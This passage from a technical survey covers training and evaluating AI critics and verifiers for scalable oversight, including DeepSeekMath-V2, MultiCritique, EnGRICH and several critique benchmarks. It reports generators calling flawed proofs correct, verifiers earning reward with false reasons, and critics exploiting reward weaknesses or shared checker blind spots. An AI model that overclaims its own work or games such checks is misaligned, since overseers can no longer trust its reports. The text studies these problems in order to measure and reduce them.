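| Reports no errors | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The new reward is a product, so a correct score can no longer make up for an analysis that is entirely false. But the rating is coarse, since an analysis with ten complaints gets 0.5 whether one or nine of them are false.

On proofs held out from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. This suggests that rewarding the verifier only for its scores had left false reasons in its analyses. However, the ratings came from the second verifier, and the first verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. Mathematicians' ratings of the new analyses would be stronger evidence, but the paper reports none.

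The team also used the second verifier's skill to make the generator more honest about its own proofs. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the generator tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. In the final training, the proof's score counted for 76% of the generator's maximum reward, and an accurate self-assessment whose claims held up counted for the other 24%. If the proof is fatally flawed, the generator receives 0.24 for describing the flaw accurately and nothing for claiming success. If the proof has a minor error, the generator receives 0.62 for an accurate assessment and 0.50 for claiming the proof is perfect.

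### Replacing human labels with repeated checks

As the generator improved, its remaining errors became harder to find, and mathematicians needed longer to score its proofs. Shao and colleagues first gave them several of the verifier's analyses to read alongside each proof. They noticed that the mathematicians were now mostly doing what the second verifier did, which was checking reported errors. So they automated the labelling:

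1. The verifier analyses the same proof several times.
2. For each analysis that reports an error, the model makes several second-level checks, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score.
4. If no reported error survives the checks, the proof receives a 1.
5. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to mathematicians.

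Repeated analysis helps because a verifier may find an error on one attempt and miss it on another. If each attempt has a 10% chance of finding an error, 64 independent attempts will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time (0.9⁶⁴). The second-level checks are needed because more attempts also produce more invented errors, any one of which could otherwise lower the score of a correct proof.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely. Shao and colleagues write that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no number.

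### MultiCritique and claims from several models

A year earlier, *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had used checks on individual claims to prepare training data. Its method, MultiCritique, starts by having four models, including GPT-4, critique the same answer independently. Each critique is a list of units, and each unit describes one flaw, with its location, its severity, the criterion it violates and a suggested fix.

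GPT-4 then reads all four critiques together and assigns each unit to one of seven quality categories, which describe mistakes in the critique rather than in the answer. Human annotators had defined these categories and given them severity scores from 1 to 5. GPT-4 also combines the good units into a final critique. A critic with 7 billion parameters first learned to imitate these combined critiques. The data cost about $0.29 per example, compared with about $8 for a human-written critique.

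For reinforcement learning, Lan and colleagues added up the severity scores of each critique's mistakes. If the totals for two critiques of the same answer differed by more than 5, the one with the lower total became the preferred critique. They gave the combined critique, which GPT-4 wrote, a total of 0, assuming it contained no mistakes.

Scoring a critique by the summed severity of its false claims favours critiques that say little. If a critique makes ten claims and two are false, each with a severity of 3, its total is 6. A critique that makes one trivial true remark has a total of 0, so it ranks higher even if the longer critique contains the most important discovery.

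To counter this, the team applied a second filter, keeping a pair only if the preferred critique led to better revisions on average. Four small models each revised the answer eight times with each critique. The team compared revised mathematics answers with the known result and used a reward model to judge revisions on other tasks. They then trained a reward model for critiques on the remaining 19,700 pairs and trained the critic against it with PPO.

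On CriticEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 rates critiques from 1 to 10, the imitation-trained critic scored 5.71. Reinforcement learning with the filter raised the score to 6.07, but without the filter it lowered the score to 4.84. So GPT-4's labels for individual claims were not good enough to train on by themselves, at least in this setup.

The paper reports the rise from 5.71 to 6.07 as a 6.3% absolute improvement, next to a 0.51% improvement on CriticBench, which tests whether a critic recognises correct answers. These percentages are not comparable, because the first is the gain of 0.36 points divided by the earlier score, while the second is the difference between F1 scores of 75.15 and 75.66. Lan and colleagues had reported the gain from imitation, from 3.73 to 5.71, as 19.8% by dividing it by the full ten-point scale. Calculated that way, the gain from reinforcement learning is 3.6%.

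The two numbers may still reflect a real difference. The preference pairs contained only the lists of flaws, not the critic's overall score for each answer. CriticBench uses only that score, so training had no direct effect on what it measures. This would fit the DeepSeek result, in which the reasons improved but the verdicts did not. But although the overall change on CriticBench was small, F1 rose by 4.5 points in symbolic reasoning and 5.9 in algorithmic reasoning, fell by 2.0 in commonsense reasoning and hardly moved in mathematics and code. The critic's scores on CriticEval also agreed better with people's after training.

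Another possibility is that GPT-4 overrates the trained critiques. Its average rating for critiques of mathematical answers rose by about one point in both formats tested. But when five models used the critiques to revise answers to mathematical and programming problems, the pass rate barely changed (19.33% before reinforcement learning and 19.26% after). Lan and colleagues attribute this to instability in how revisions are measured. It may also mean that GPT-4 gave higher ratings to critiques that were no more useful.

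### EnGRICH and the points a critique should make

*EnGRICH* starts from the points a good critique should contain. It trains a generative reward model to compare two answers. Of the 60,000 training pairs, 12,000 have critiques written by people, and the rest have only a label for the better answer.

Another model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned the human critiques into checklists of key points. A "rubric generator" learned to write such a checklist, with one to five points, from the question and the two answers alone. A separate checker learned to compare a critique with the checklist and label each point as matched, missing or incorrect. Suppose the checklist includes the point that answer B contains a multiplication error. If a critique only calls B less detailed, the point is missing, and if it says B's calculation is right, the point is incorrect. With *m* matched, *u* missing and *e* incorrect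 points, the critique's score and reward are

$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e},\qquad R=\begin{cases}1+0.5\,q & \text{if the model chose the better answer}\\ 0 & \text{if it chose the worse answer}\end{cases}$$

Output in the wrong format receives a reward of −1. A critique that matches three of five points, misses one and gets one wrong has a *q* of 6/9, or 0.67, and receives a reward of 1.33 if the choice is right. If it had left out the point it got wrong, *q* would have been 0.75. A good critique receives no reward if the choice is wrong, because the researchers feared that rewarding it would let the model's critiques improve while its choices got worse.

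When all eight critiques of a pair lead to the wrong choice, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing. The model then receives one of its failed critiques with the labelled checklist and tries again, without being told which answer is better. If it now chooses correctly, the new critique replaces the failed one in the group.

The rubric generator also trains throughout. For pairs with human critiques, its reward depends on whether its checklist ranks the model's critiques in the same order as the human-derived checklist. For the other 48,000 pairs, four-fifths of the data, its reward depends on whether the checklist gives higher scores to critiques that led to the right choice. On those pairs, the generator learns from whether the verdict was correct, even though its checklist is meant to assess more than the verdict.

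*EnGRICH* reports that both choices and critiques improved. The table gives results for a model based on Gemma3-12B. Agreement with human critiques is the measure described earlier, multiplied by 100. A critique counts as unreliable if it leads to the right choice but shares too few of its main arguments with the human critique.

| Version | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Agreement with human critiques | Unreliable critiques among correct choices |
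|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 70.3% | 19.4 | 17.1% |
| Without the reward for matched points | 68.2% | 15.0 | 25.8% |
| Rubric generator fixed after initial training | 66.7% | 16.4 | 23.0% |

Both parts clearly contribute, and a smaller model based on Qwen3-4B shows the same pattern. But even the complete method scores below 20 out of 100 for agreement with human critiques. Many of the claims that don't match the human critiques may be true, but the model makes many correct choices using arguments unlike the ones people gave.

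The better critiques also made the model more useful for training other models. A policy trained with a reward model that had been rewarded only for its choices fell from 84.84% to 83.73% accuracy on one instruction-following test. The same policy reached 87.06% when trained with the *EnGRICH* model instead.

### Whether judging a critique is easier than writing one

Each of these methods relies on a checker to decide whether a critique is right, so someone still has to determine whether the checker is right. A second checker could check the first, but it would need checking too. This is not a problem if each level is easier to check than the one before, because people will eventually reach a level that they can judge reliably.

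In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) argue that checking a critique is easier than checking the work it criticises. (They are a different team from the one that ran the persuasion experiments.) Checking a long proof is hard, but a critique points to a particular step, so its reader only has to examine that step. They compare this to an organisation in which managers judge their subordinates' assessments instead of going through every detail themselves.

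In a test of the idea, 32 graduates worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered a question directly. Others read two answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the next level, participants read two such critiques with the original answers and again gave their own. Accuracy rose at every level, but people at higher levels also built on more work by others. The table therefore includes a fair comparison, a majority vote that takes about the same total effort.

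| Questions | One answer | Vote of answers | One critique | Vote of critiques | One critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 58.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.4% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

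The critique of critiques matched or beat a vote of critiques, but its lead was at most 4 points, and one question is worth 1.6 points. Participants were usually a little faster and more confident at the higher level, although in mathematics they took slightly longer. A third level raised accuracy further on the two sets where it was tried, to 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics.

The results were less consistent when people judged critiques that a model had written of its own answers. On their own, participants solved 43.8% of the harder mathematics questions. They reached 68.8% when they critiqued answers by a 72-billion-parameter model, 70.3% when they judged its critiques, and 65.6% when they judged its critiques of critiques. With a smaller model, accuracy also fell at this third level, in both mathematics and English. These drops amount to only one to three questions, but they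 don't support the idea that every further level helps. Wen, Lou and colleagues found "notable limitations" in models' higher-order critiques when models did all the judging, which is the case closest to training, where the checker is also a model.

Participants in the experiment had to find the right answer to the question at every level, whereas DeepSeek's second verifier has the narrower task of deciding whether reported errors exist. This task is easiest when the evidence is in the text. A checker can compare an alleged quotation with the proof, so it should catch the kind of made-up quotation that fooled the judge in Kenton and colleagues' debate experiments. But when a claim depends on knowledge outside the text, as in Saunders and colleagues' example about climate policy, a second judge may know no more about it than the first.

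In practice, developers rely on human labels to avoid needing an endless chain of verifiers. In DeepSeekMath-V2, mathematicians supplied the initial labels for both the verifier and the second verifier that checks its critiques. The only check on the second verifier during training is a majority vote of its own judgements. This works as long as the errors in later rounds resemble those the mathematicians rated at the start.

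### Errors that the critic and the checker share

A checker can't correct a mistake it would make itself. Suppose a critic includes a false claim in 15% of its critiques, and a checker rejects 80% of false claims. If their mistakes are independent, one check leaves a false claim in 3% of critiques, and a majority vote of five checks leaves one in about 0.9%. Now suppose half of the false claims come from misconceptions the critic and checker share, so the checker always accepts them. One check then leaves a false claim in 9% of critiques, and five checks still leave one in about 8%.

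Reinforcement learning makes this worse. False claims that the checker rejects receive less reward, so they become rarer, while those it accepts can receive the full reward. A growing share of the remaining false claims are therefore ones the checker can't detect. Its ratings then rise whether or not these undetected claims have become more common. In the DeepSeek experiment, the ratings rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

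The models involved are closely related, which is a reason to expect them to share mistakes. After the second stage of training, a single DeepSeek model could do the work of both verifiers, and the final generator starts from a verifier and checks its own proofs. In *EnGRICH*, the critic, the rubric generator and the checker are separately trained additions to the same base model. In MultiCritique, GPT-4 wrote some of the critiques, judged them, summarised them and later graded the trained critic.

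None of these papers measures how often the critic and the checker make the same mistake, but MultiCritique contains some indirect evidence. Using GPT-4's labels without the revision filter produced a critic that GPT-4 itself rated worse. When grading, GPT-4 could compare critiques with ones written by people, which it did not have when labelling claims. Instability in reinforcement learning could also explain the lower rating. If the human-written critiques made the difference, giving a checker a trustworthy reference may help more than asking it again.

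Using a different model can also help. Lan and colleagues kept their four critics from discussing the answers because a preliminary study showed that models are easily influenced by one another's critiques. They also used models from four different families to write the revisions. But the reward model that compared most of the revisions came from the same InternLM family as the critic, so the filter was only partly independent.

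DeepSeekMath-V2's contest results are the best evidence that shared mistakes can remain manageable. On 24 problems from three competitions, the system refined its proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it reached the attempt limit. Mathematicians then graded the best proof for each problem and judged 20 problems fully solved. According to Shao and colleagues, the proofs of these 20 had passed every check. For the other four, the generator "typically" identified the real errors in its own proofs. If the model had often missed its own mistakes, the mathematicians should have found more wrong proofs that had passed every check. However, 24 problems is a small sample, and the result reflects the complete system, so it doesn't show how much the second verifier contributed.

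### Omissions

Checking the claims a critique makes cannot reveal what it leaves out. If an analysis reports no errors in a proof, DeepSeek's instructions require the second verifier to treat that part of the analysis as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors.

Only the first part of the reward, for the correct score, discourages a verifier from reporting nothing. It works well when the proof has a fatal error, because a verifier that reports nothing and gives a 1 earns 0. For a proof that the mathematicians scored 0.5, the same response earns 0.5. A verifier that reports a single suspected error and gives the correct score earns 1 if the error is real and 0 if it is not. On such a proof, reporting the error increases the expected reward only if the error is more than 50% likely to be real. A verifier can also earn the full reward by naming only one of three fatal gaps, since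 one is enough to justify the score of 0.

Automatic labelling removes part of this protection. If every analysis misses an error, the proof receives a label of 1 and may enter the training data as correct. A later verifier that finds the error and scores the proof 0 receives no reward, however accurate its explanation. The extra computation makes this less likely, but only for errors that the verifier sometimes finds.

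The checklist in *EnGRICH* penalises omissions, but the checker only covers points on the list, so a critique can add a false claim about something else without lowering its reward. Developers could penalise both false claims and omissions by checking each claim and also comparing the critique with a list of known problems. A critique could still miss problems that aren't on the list without being penalised. Deliberately inserted errors, like those in CriticGPT's training data, guarantee at least one known problem, but only of a kind that somebody thought to insert.

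## Measuring critique quality with benchmarks

A critic's training reward is a poor measure of its final quality, because the critic may have learned to exploit the reward's weaknesses, so comparing critics requires a separate test. Benchmarks have no answer key for critiques either, so their designers must also use a substitute. They compare the critique with a reference critique, have a model rate it, check its verdict, or test the correction it leads to. Two critics can score the same on one of these measures and very differently on another.

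### Counting claims against a reference critique

*The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures a critique's precision and recall with a procedure called MetaCritique. GPT-4 first writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the answer under review. It then splits the reference critique and the critique being tested into "atomic information units", the smallest statements that make sense on their own. For precision, GPT-4 judges whether each unit of the tested critique is factual. For recall, it judges whether the tested critique states or implies each unit of the reference critique.

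Suppose a critique makes five claims, three of which are true, and the answer has four real flaws, two of which the critique names. Precision is 3/5 = 0.6 and recall is 2/4 = 0.5. Their harmonic mean is the F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.6\times 0.5}{0.6+0.5}\approx 0.55$$

The third true claim might be a nitpick or a piece of deserved praise. It raises precision and leaves recall unchanged.

This calculation assumes that the reference critique lists all four flaws. If it omits one, the tested critique's score depends on which flaw is missing. Recall rises to 2/3 and F1 to 0.63 if the tested critique also missed that flaw, but recall falls to 1/3 and F1 to 0.43 if the tested critique found it.

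F1 scores from different papers may also measure different things. MetaCritique gives credit for a true claim that the reference lacks, but *EnGRICH* and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* do not. If only the two named flaws in the example match the human critique, precision falls to 0.4 and F1 to 0.44 under their measures.

To test MetaCritique, Sun and colleagues collected 300 critiques of 100 flawed answers and had postgraduate students judge each unit in place of GPT-4. GPT-4's F1 scores correlated with the students' at 0.84 for human-written critiques and 0.89 for model-written ones. When GPT-4 instead gave each critique a single rating from 1 to 7, the correlations were only 0.51 and 0.39. Breaking the critique into small factual questions made GPT-4 a better judge. But the students worked with GPT-4's references and its division into units, so neither set of scores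 accounted for flaws that GPT-4's reference critiques missed. Separate raters gave the reference critiques an average of 6.56 out of 7, which suggests they were good but doesn't establish that they were complete.

The procedure also favours long critiques. Human-written critiques had the highest precision of any group on the 2024 leaderboard, 83.2%, but their F1 score of 64.0 was below GPT-3.5's 68.7 and the 71.1 of Auto-J, a small open critic. The human critiques averaged 3.3 units each, while GPT-4's reference critiques averaged 7.0. A critique that names only the one error that ruins an answer will score badly on recall. Sun and colleagues also advise against using recall for creative tasks, where good critiques of the same text can have little in common.

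### Asking a model to rate the critique

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICEVAL*, kept the overall rating but gave the judge a better reference. Their benchmark covers nine tasks, including translation, chat, mathematics and programming, and tests four abilities:

- criticising one answer ("feedback")
- comparing two answers
- revising an answer ("correction")
- judging another model's critique ("meta-feedback")

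GPT-4-turbo drafted the reference critiques, and human annotators revised them. For mathematics and programming, GPT-4-turbo had access to the correct solutions. To score a new critique, GPT-4 rates it from 1 to 10 against the reference, which is fixed at 8.

GPT-4-turbo's ratings of feedback agreed much more closely with experts' ratings when it saw the human-revised references. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the rank correlation was 66 with the references and 47 without them. The average for human raters was 79. With references, GPT-4 came closer to the human level on comparisons (70 against 77) and corrections (82 against 87). A model's rating of a critique deserves much less trust when the model has no reference to compare the critique with.

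Agreement with experts also depends on the judge and the task. Averaged over the models that Lan and colleagues tested, it was 23 in mathematics and programming and only 3 on the five language tasks, even with references. A benchmark that replaces GPT-4 with a cheaper judge may therefore barely measure critique quality.

An overall rating does not distinguish between a critic that misses errors and one that invents them. When annotators sorted the failures by hand, missed errors were among the most common failures in the feedback task. The judge may also give higher scores to critiques written in its own style. In 2024, GPT-4-turbo had the highest feedback score, 7.84 against 5.21 for GPT-3.5, but it had also drafted the references. Humans revised those drafts, which probably reduced this advantage without removing it.

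### Checking only the verdict

A benchmark that scores only the critic's verdict needs no judge. In CriticBench (2024, not the 2023 benchmark of the same name), a model critiques a solution and then judges whether it is correct, and this judgement is compared with the known result. JudgeBench, also from 2024, tests how well a model chooses between two answers to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. These scores are objective and easy to compute, but a critic can get a perfect score on either benchmark without giving any valid reasons.

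Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, measured how often this happens. They used CriticBench's prompts to have Qwen2.5-72B criticise solutions to competition mathematics problems, and graduate students checked the critiques. The verdict was correct in 81.3% of cases, but 26.0% of all critiques had a correct verdict and a poor analysis, for example by rejecting a wrong solution without finding the real error. So nearly a third (26.0/81.3) of the critiques that CriticBench would count as successes were bad.

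The same table lists 14.6% of the critiques as high quality despite a wrong verdict. This figure mostly results from the students' instructions, so it is weak evidence that judging critiques by their verdicts misses good work. For critiques with a wrong verdict, the students only had to decide whether the analysis contradicted the verdict. A critique that approved every step of a wrong solution was consistent, so it counted as high quality.

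### Scoring the correction

RealCritic gives credit for a critique only if a correct answer follows. It contains 2,093 solutions, about half of them correct, to problems from five mathematics datasets and three multiple-choice datasets. The model under test criticises the solution step by step, stops at the first error it finds, and continues from there to a corrected answer. If it finds no error, it repeats the original answer. The score is the share of final answers that are right, so a model that approved every solution would get about 50%.

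Tang and colleagues chose solutions that would be hard to judge. They removed questions that every source model had answered correctly. They used the strongest model's solution when several models had failed on a question, because a strong model's wrong solution usually contains detailed reasoning that a critic can search for the error. For correct solutions, they preferred weaker models, which often reach the right answer through doubtful steps.

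The table gives average accuracy over the eight sets in January 2025. All six models are now old, so the scores are mainly useful for understanding the test.

| Model | Solving directly | After criticising its own solution | After criticising other models' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral-Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
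| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

The paper's main finding is that o1-mini, the only model of the six trained to reason at length, was a much better critic than models that solved problems about as well. It was the only one that improved its own answers by criticising them, and it gained the most from criticising other models' solutions.

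The first half of this finding is weaker than it looks. When solving problems directly, o1-mini scored only 68.1% on ARC, a set of school science questions on which every other model scored at least 86%. It scored 20.1% on college mathematics, about half the other models' scores. Such low scores from a strong model suggest a problem with how it presented its answers. Its two largest gains from self-criticism were on these two sets. On the other sets, self-criticism lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.9 points. The result for other models' solutions is more reliable because it doesn't depend on o1-mini's direct answers.

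That result also suggests that the test measures more than problem-solving. Qwen2.5-72B-Math was the best solver but only third best at criticising other models' solutions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all six models scored below 50% at this kind of criticism, so they would have scored higher by approving every solution.

Still, the same model writes both the critique and the correction, so it can ignore the solution it was given, solve the problem itself and write a critique to match. Tang and colleagues told the models to criticise first, and reviewers found that 98 of 100 sampled outputs complied. But reviewers can only check the order of the visible output, and a reasoning model such as o1-mini can solve the whole problem before its visible critique begins. Using a frozen generator to write the corrections, as in CTRL's training, would at least separate the critic's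 skill from the reviser's, although a critique could still reveal the solution.

Critics can rank differently when judged by their corrections than when judged by their verdicts. Xi and colleagues showed this when they compared a verdict-only critic with CTRL's critic.

### When the measures disagree

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of 19 models with the reasons they gave. Each model chose the better of two answers and listed its main reasons. The team had turned human experts' reasons into checklists of three to seven points, and another model matched each of the first model's reasons to at most one point. A model's "rationale consistency" is the share of the checklist it recovers, averaged over all pairs of answers.

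In one example, a user asks for advertisements for a game called Tips, each under 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both choose the same answer as the human experts. o3 identifies that the rejected answer exceeds the limit and never mentions the game's name, and it gives three of the experts' four points. o3-mini gives none of them. It cites as strengths the chosen answer's emoji and a heading that claims the texts are under 100 characters, without checking whether they are. Across the whole benchmark, the two models chose about equally well, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

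Reinforcement learning can widen this gap. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only for its choices, it agreed with people's choices more often, but its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding the reasons as well raised consistency to 0.37. Agreement with people's choices improved under both methods, so measuring it alone would have missed the decline in the first model's reasons.

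The ranking of critics can also depend on the measure. *EnGRICH*'s ablation study compares five versions of one critic. The version trained without a reward for matching the checklist ranks third by average accuracy on seven benchmarks but last by agreement with human critiques.

Even two measures of the reasons models give can leave very different impressions of the same models. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted a right choice as spurious if its explanation missed the decisive factors. On HelpSteer3, a set of answer pairs with human reviews, they judged only 11.7% of GPT-5's right choices to be spurious when the model reasoned before answering. Wang and colleagues drew their main checklists from the same data, and even their best models recovered only about 40% of the points. Both findings can be true, because a model that gives the decisive reason but omits smaller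 ones would pass Lai and colleagues' test and lose marks on Wang and colleagues'. The references also differ, since Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro merge the human reviews into a single explanation, and another model may agree with that more readily than with a list of separate human remarks.

Automatic measures of text similarity are even less informative. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on open-ended aesthetic critiques. It compared their critiques with human ones on four standard similarity scores, using the similarity between different people's critiques as the baseline. All nine models were above this baseline on two of the scores and at or below it on the other two. The paper concludes that the apparently superhuman results are a measurement artifact. One of the scores was roughly 0.6 for every model, as one would expect if it mainly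 detected a shared topic.

Measures of critique quality can be judged by how well they predict whether a critic will be useful. Lai and colleagues used several generative reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter assistant, then tested the assistant on eight benchmarks. The assistant's average result had a correlation of 0.37 with the reward model's accuracy on HelpSteer3, but 0.95 with the share of cases in which the reward model made the right choice for sound reasons. Two of the reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had similar accuracy (74.7% and 74.1%), but RRM-32B made 59.0% of its right choices for unsound reasons, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. The assistant trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward rose.

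This is good evidence that a benchmark should assess reasons as well as verdicts. The exact correlation deserves less weight, because it comes from a handful of reward models, some of which Lai and colleagues had trained specifically to give sound reasons. Their test also concerns critics that supply a reward, and a measure that predicts success there may not predict how much a critique helps a person.

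### Trained critics against prompted frontier models

Much of the early evidence for training critics came from trained critics beating models that were only prompted. CriticGPT beat ChatGPT in 2024, and CTRL's critic led to more correct programs than GPT-4o's critiques did. But in 2024, the MultiCritique critic that Lan and colleagues trained scored about three points below GPT-4 on CriticBench. General models have since become much better, so a win over GPT-4o is no longer a strong argument for training a separate critic.

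The table compares models using more recent results, from Lai and colleagues in February 2026. The first three models received only a prompt and reasoned before answering. The last two are versions of Qwen3-14B trained with PPO. "Sound" is the share of all pairs on which the model made the right choice for sound reasons.

| Model | HelpSteer3: right choice | HelpSteer3: sound | RewardBench 2: right choice | RewardBench 2: sound |
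|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.0% | 67.1% | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.9% | 69.9% | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 73.7% | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 74.1% | 44.5% | 87.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for its choice | 75.5% | 40.1% | 88.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for choice and reasons | 76.3% | 54.0% | 92.0% | 78.5% |

The best trained critic chooses correctly about as often as GPT-5 on HelpSteer3 and Gemini 3 Pro on RewardBench 2. But it scores more than ten points below GPT-5 on both benchmarks when graded on whether its reasons are sound. Gemini 3 Pro's scores on this measure are probably too high, because it wrote the references and judged the explanations. The trained critic had also learned from references written by Gemini 3 Pro, which should have helped it on this test, but it still scored below models from other companies.

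The trained critics look better on JudgeBench. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues reported 82.0% for a 30-billion-parameter model rewarded for both its choices and its reasons, and 75.7% for the same model rewarded only for its choices. The prompted models in their table scored below 82.0%, with 78.8% for DeepSeek-R1-0528, 64.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.8% for GPT-4o. But the prompted models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and the comparison covers only verdicts.

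A small trained critic can match a much larger prompted model's verdicts at a lower running cost, but the evidence from 2026 does not show that it generally writes better critiques. These comparisons also don't separate the effect of training from the effect of size. CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT, a model from the same family, suggests that training could still improve a frontier model, but none of the 2026 results tests that.

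Prompted frontier models also have obvious weaknesses. *RPCBench* (September 2026) tests whether a model asked for a recommendation will point out a faulty premise in the request. This differs from criticising a finished answer, but both require the model to notice a problem that nobody has mentioned. GPT-5.5 detected 59.6% of the faulty premises, Claude Sonnet 4.6 58.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 60.0%. When the models detected a faulty premise, they located it well, scoring between 0.89 and 0.92 out of 1. Most of their failures were premises they did not mention at all.

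## Trading missed errors against false alarms

A critic that commented more would miss fewer problems like those models missed on *RPCBench*, but it would also make more false complaints. McAleese and colleagues saw this tradeoff throughout their work on CriticGPT. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and models that hallucinated more bugs also caught more real ones.

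This happens because some of the complaints a critic could make are almost certainly true, while others are closer to guesses. If the critic reports only the safest ones, it raises few false alarms but misses every problem it could only guess at. Each further complaint it reports is less likely to be true, but some of the guesses are right. A better critic guesses right more often, but it still has to decide how many uncertain complaints to report.

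### When a complaint is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's code reviewer, give a formula for the expected value of a comment. In shorter notation, a comment is worth making if

$$pS-V-(1-p)F>0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is the loss it prevents if correct, *V* is the effort of checking it, and *F* is the further damage it does if false.

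Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. A security hole that would later take up ten hours is worth reporting even if the critic is only 5% sure of it. A bug that would take up one hour is worth reporting if the critic is more than 37.5% sure. A typo that would take up five minutes is never worth reporting, even if the critic is certain of it, because checking the comment takes longer than that.

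The harm from missed errors and false alarms also depends on who receives the critique. When OpenAI uses automatic checks to train models that write code, it accepts false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible. For a tool that reviews human programmers' code, avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every mistake, because the tool often has to guess what the programmer intended, and people stop using a tool that bothers them too often. The formula treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but the twentieth may do much more harm than the first if it makes a programmer ignore the correct comments too.

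False alarms can do harm even when no person reads them, because a generator that follows one may break a correct program, as often happened with CTRL's supervised critic.

### How rare errors make most alarms false

Even a fairly accurate critic can raise mostly false alarms if few answers are flawed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are flawed, and a critic flags 80% of the flawed answers and 10% of the sound ones. It raises 80 true alarms and 90 false ones, so more than half of its 170 alarms are false. It also misses 20 flawed answers.

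A stricter critic might flag 50% of the flawed answers and 2% of the sound ones. The table compares the two critics at different base rates (the share of answers that are flawed).

| Flawed answers in 1,000 | Sensitive critic: flaws found | Sensitive critic: false alarms | Sensitive critic: true share of alarms | Strict critic: flaws found | Strict critic: false alarms | Strict critic: true share of alarms |
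|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% | 250 | 10 | 96% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 50 | 18 | 74% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 5 | 20 | 20% |

With 100 flawed answers, the sensitive critic finds 30 more flaws but raises 72 more false alarms. It is the better choice if missing a flaw is more than 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. With 10 flawed answers, a miss would have to be about 26 times as bad. With 500, the sensitive critic is better even if a miss is only a third as bad as a false alarm. A setting that suits a weak generator may therefore be wrong for a strong one, which makes fewer mistakes.

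Tests of critics can easily hide this problem. About half of the solutions in RealCritic are wrong, and every program in CriticGPT's two main evaluation sets contained a known bug. A critic's precision will usually be higher on such sets than in a setting where most answers are correct.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

McAleese and colleagues wanted to adjust this balance without retraining the critic. Reinforcement learning had made CriticGPT cautious. Its claims were more often true, but it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Their search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, makes the critic keep commenting and uses the reward model to choose among the results:

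1. A program starts the critique with the marker that opens a quotation, so the critic has to quote a passage from the answer and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores the versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the signal that ends each text, along with any last paragraph that quotes nothing, and adds a new opening marker. The critic continues each text in four ways.
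4. The program repeats the selection and continuation until the critic has completed four rounds.
5. The program chooses one critique from all the rounds.

The initial round produces 4 critiques and the other three produce 8 each, which makes 28. The program chooses the critique with the highest value of

$$\text{reward-model score}+b\times\text{number of quoted passages}$$

where *b* is the bonus for each passage. To see how it works, take three critiques with invented scores. Critique A quotes two passages and scores 1.0, B quotes four and scores 0.8, and C quotes seven and scores 0.1. Without a bonus, A wins. With a bonus of 0.15, the totals are 1.30, 1.40 and 1.15, so B wins. With a bonus of 0.3, they are 1.6, 2.0 and 2.2, and C wins despite its low score. Because the bonus enters only in the last step, a developer can change it and choose again from the same 28 critiques.

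McAleese and colleagues tried four bonuses. On naturally occurring bugs, larger bonuses made critiques more comprehensive but also led to more hallucinated problems and nitpicks. The researchers don't know which bonus would be best for RLHF, because finding out would require collecting separate training data for each one.

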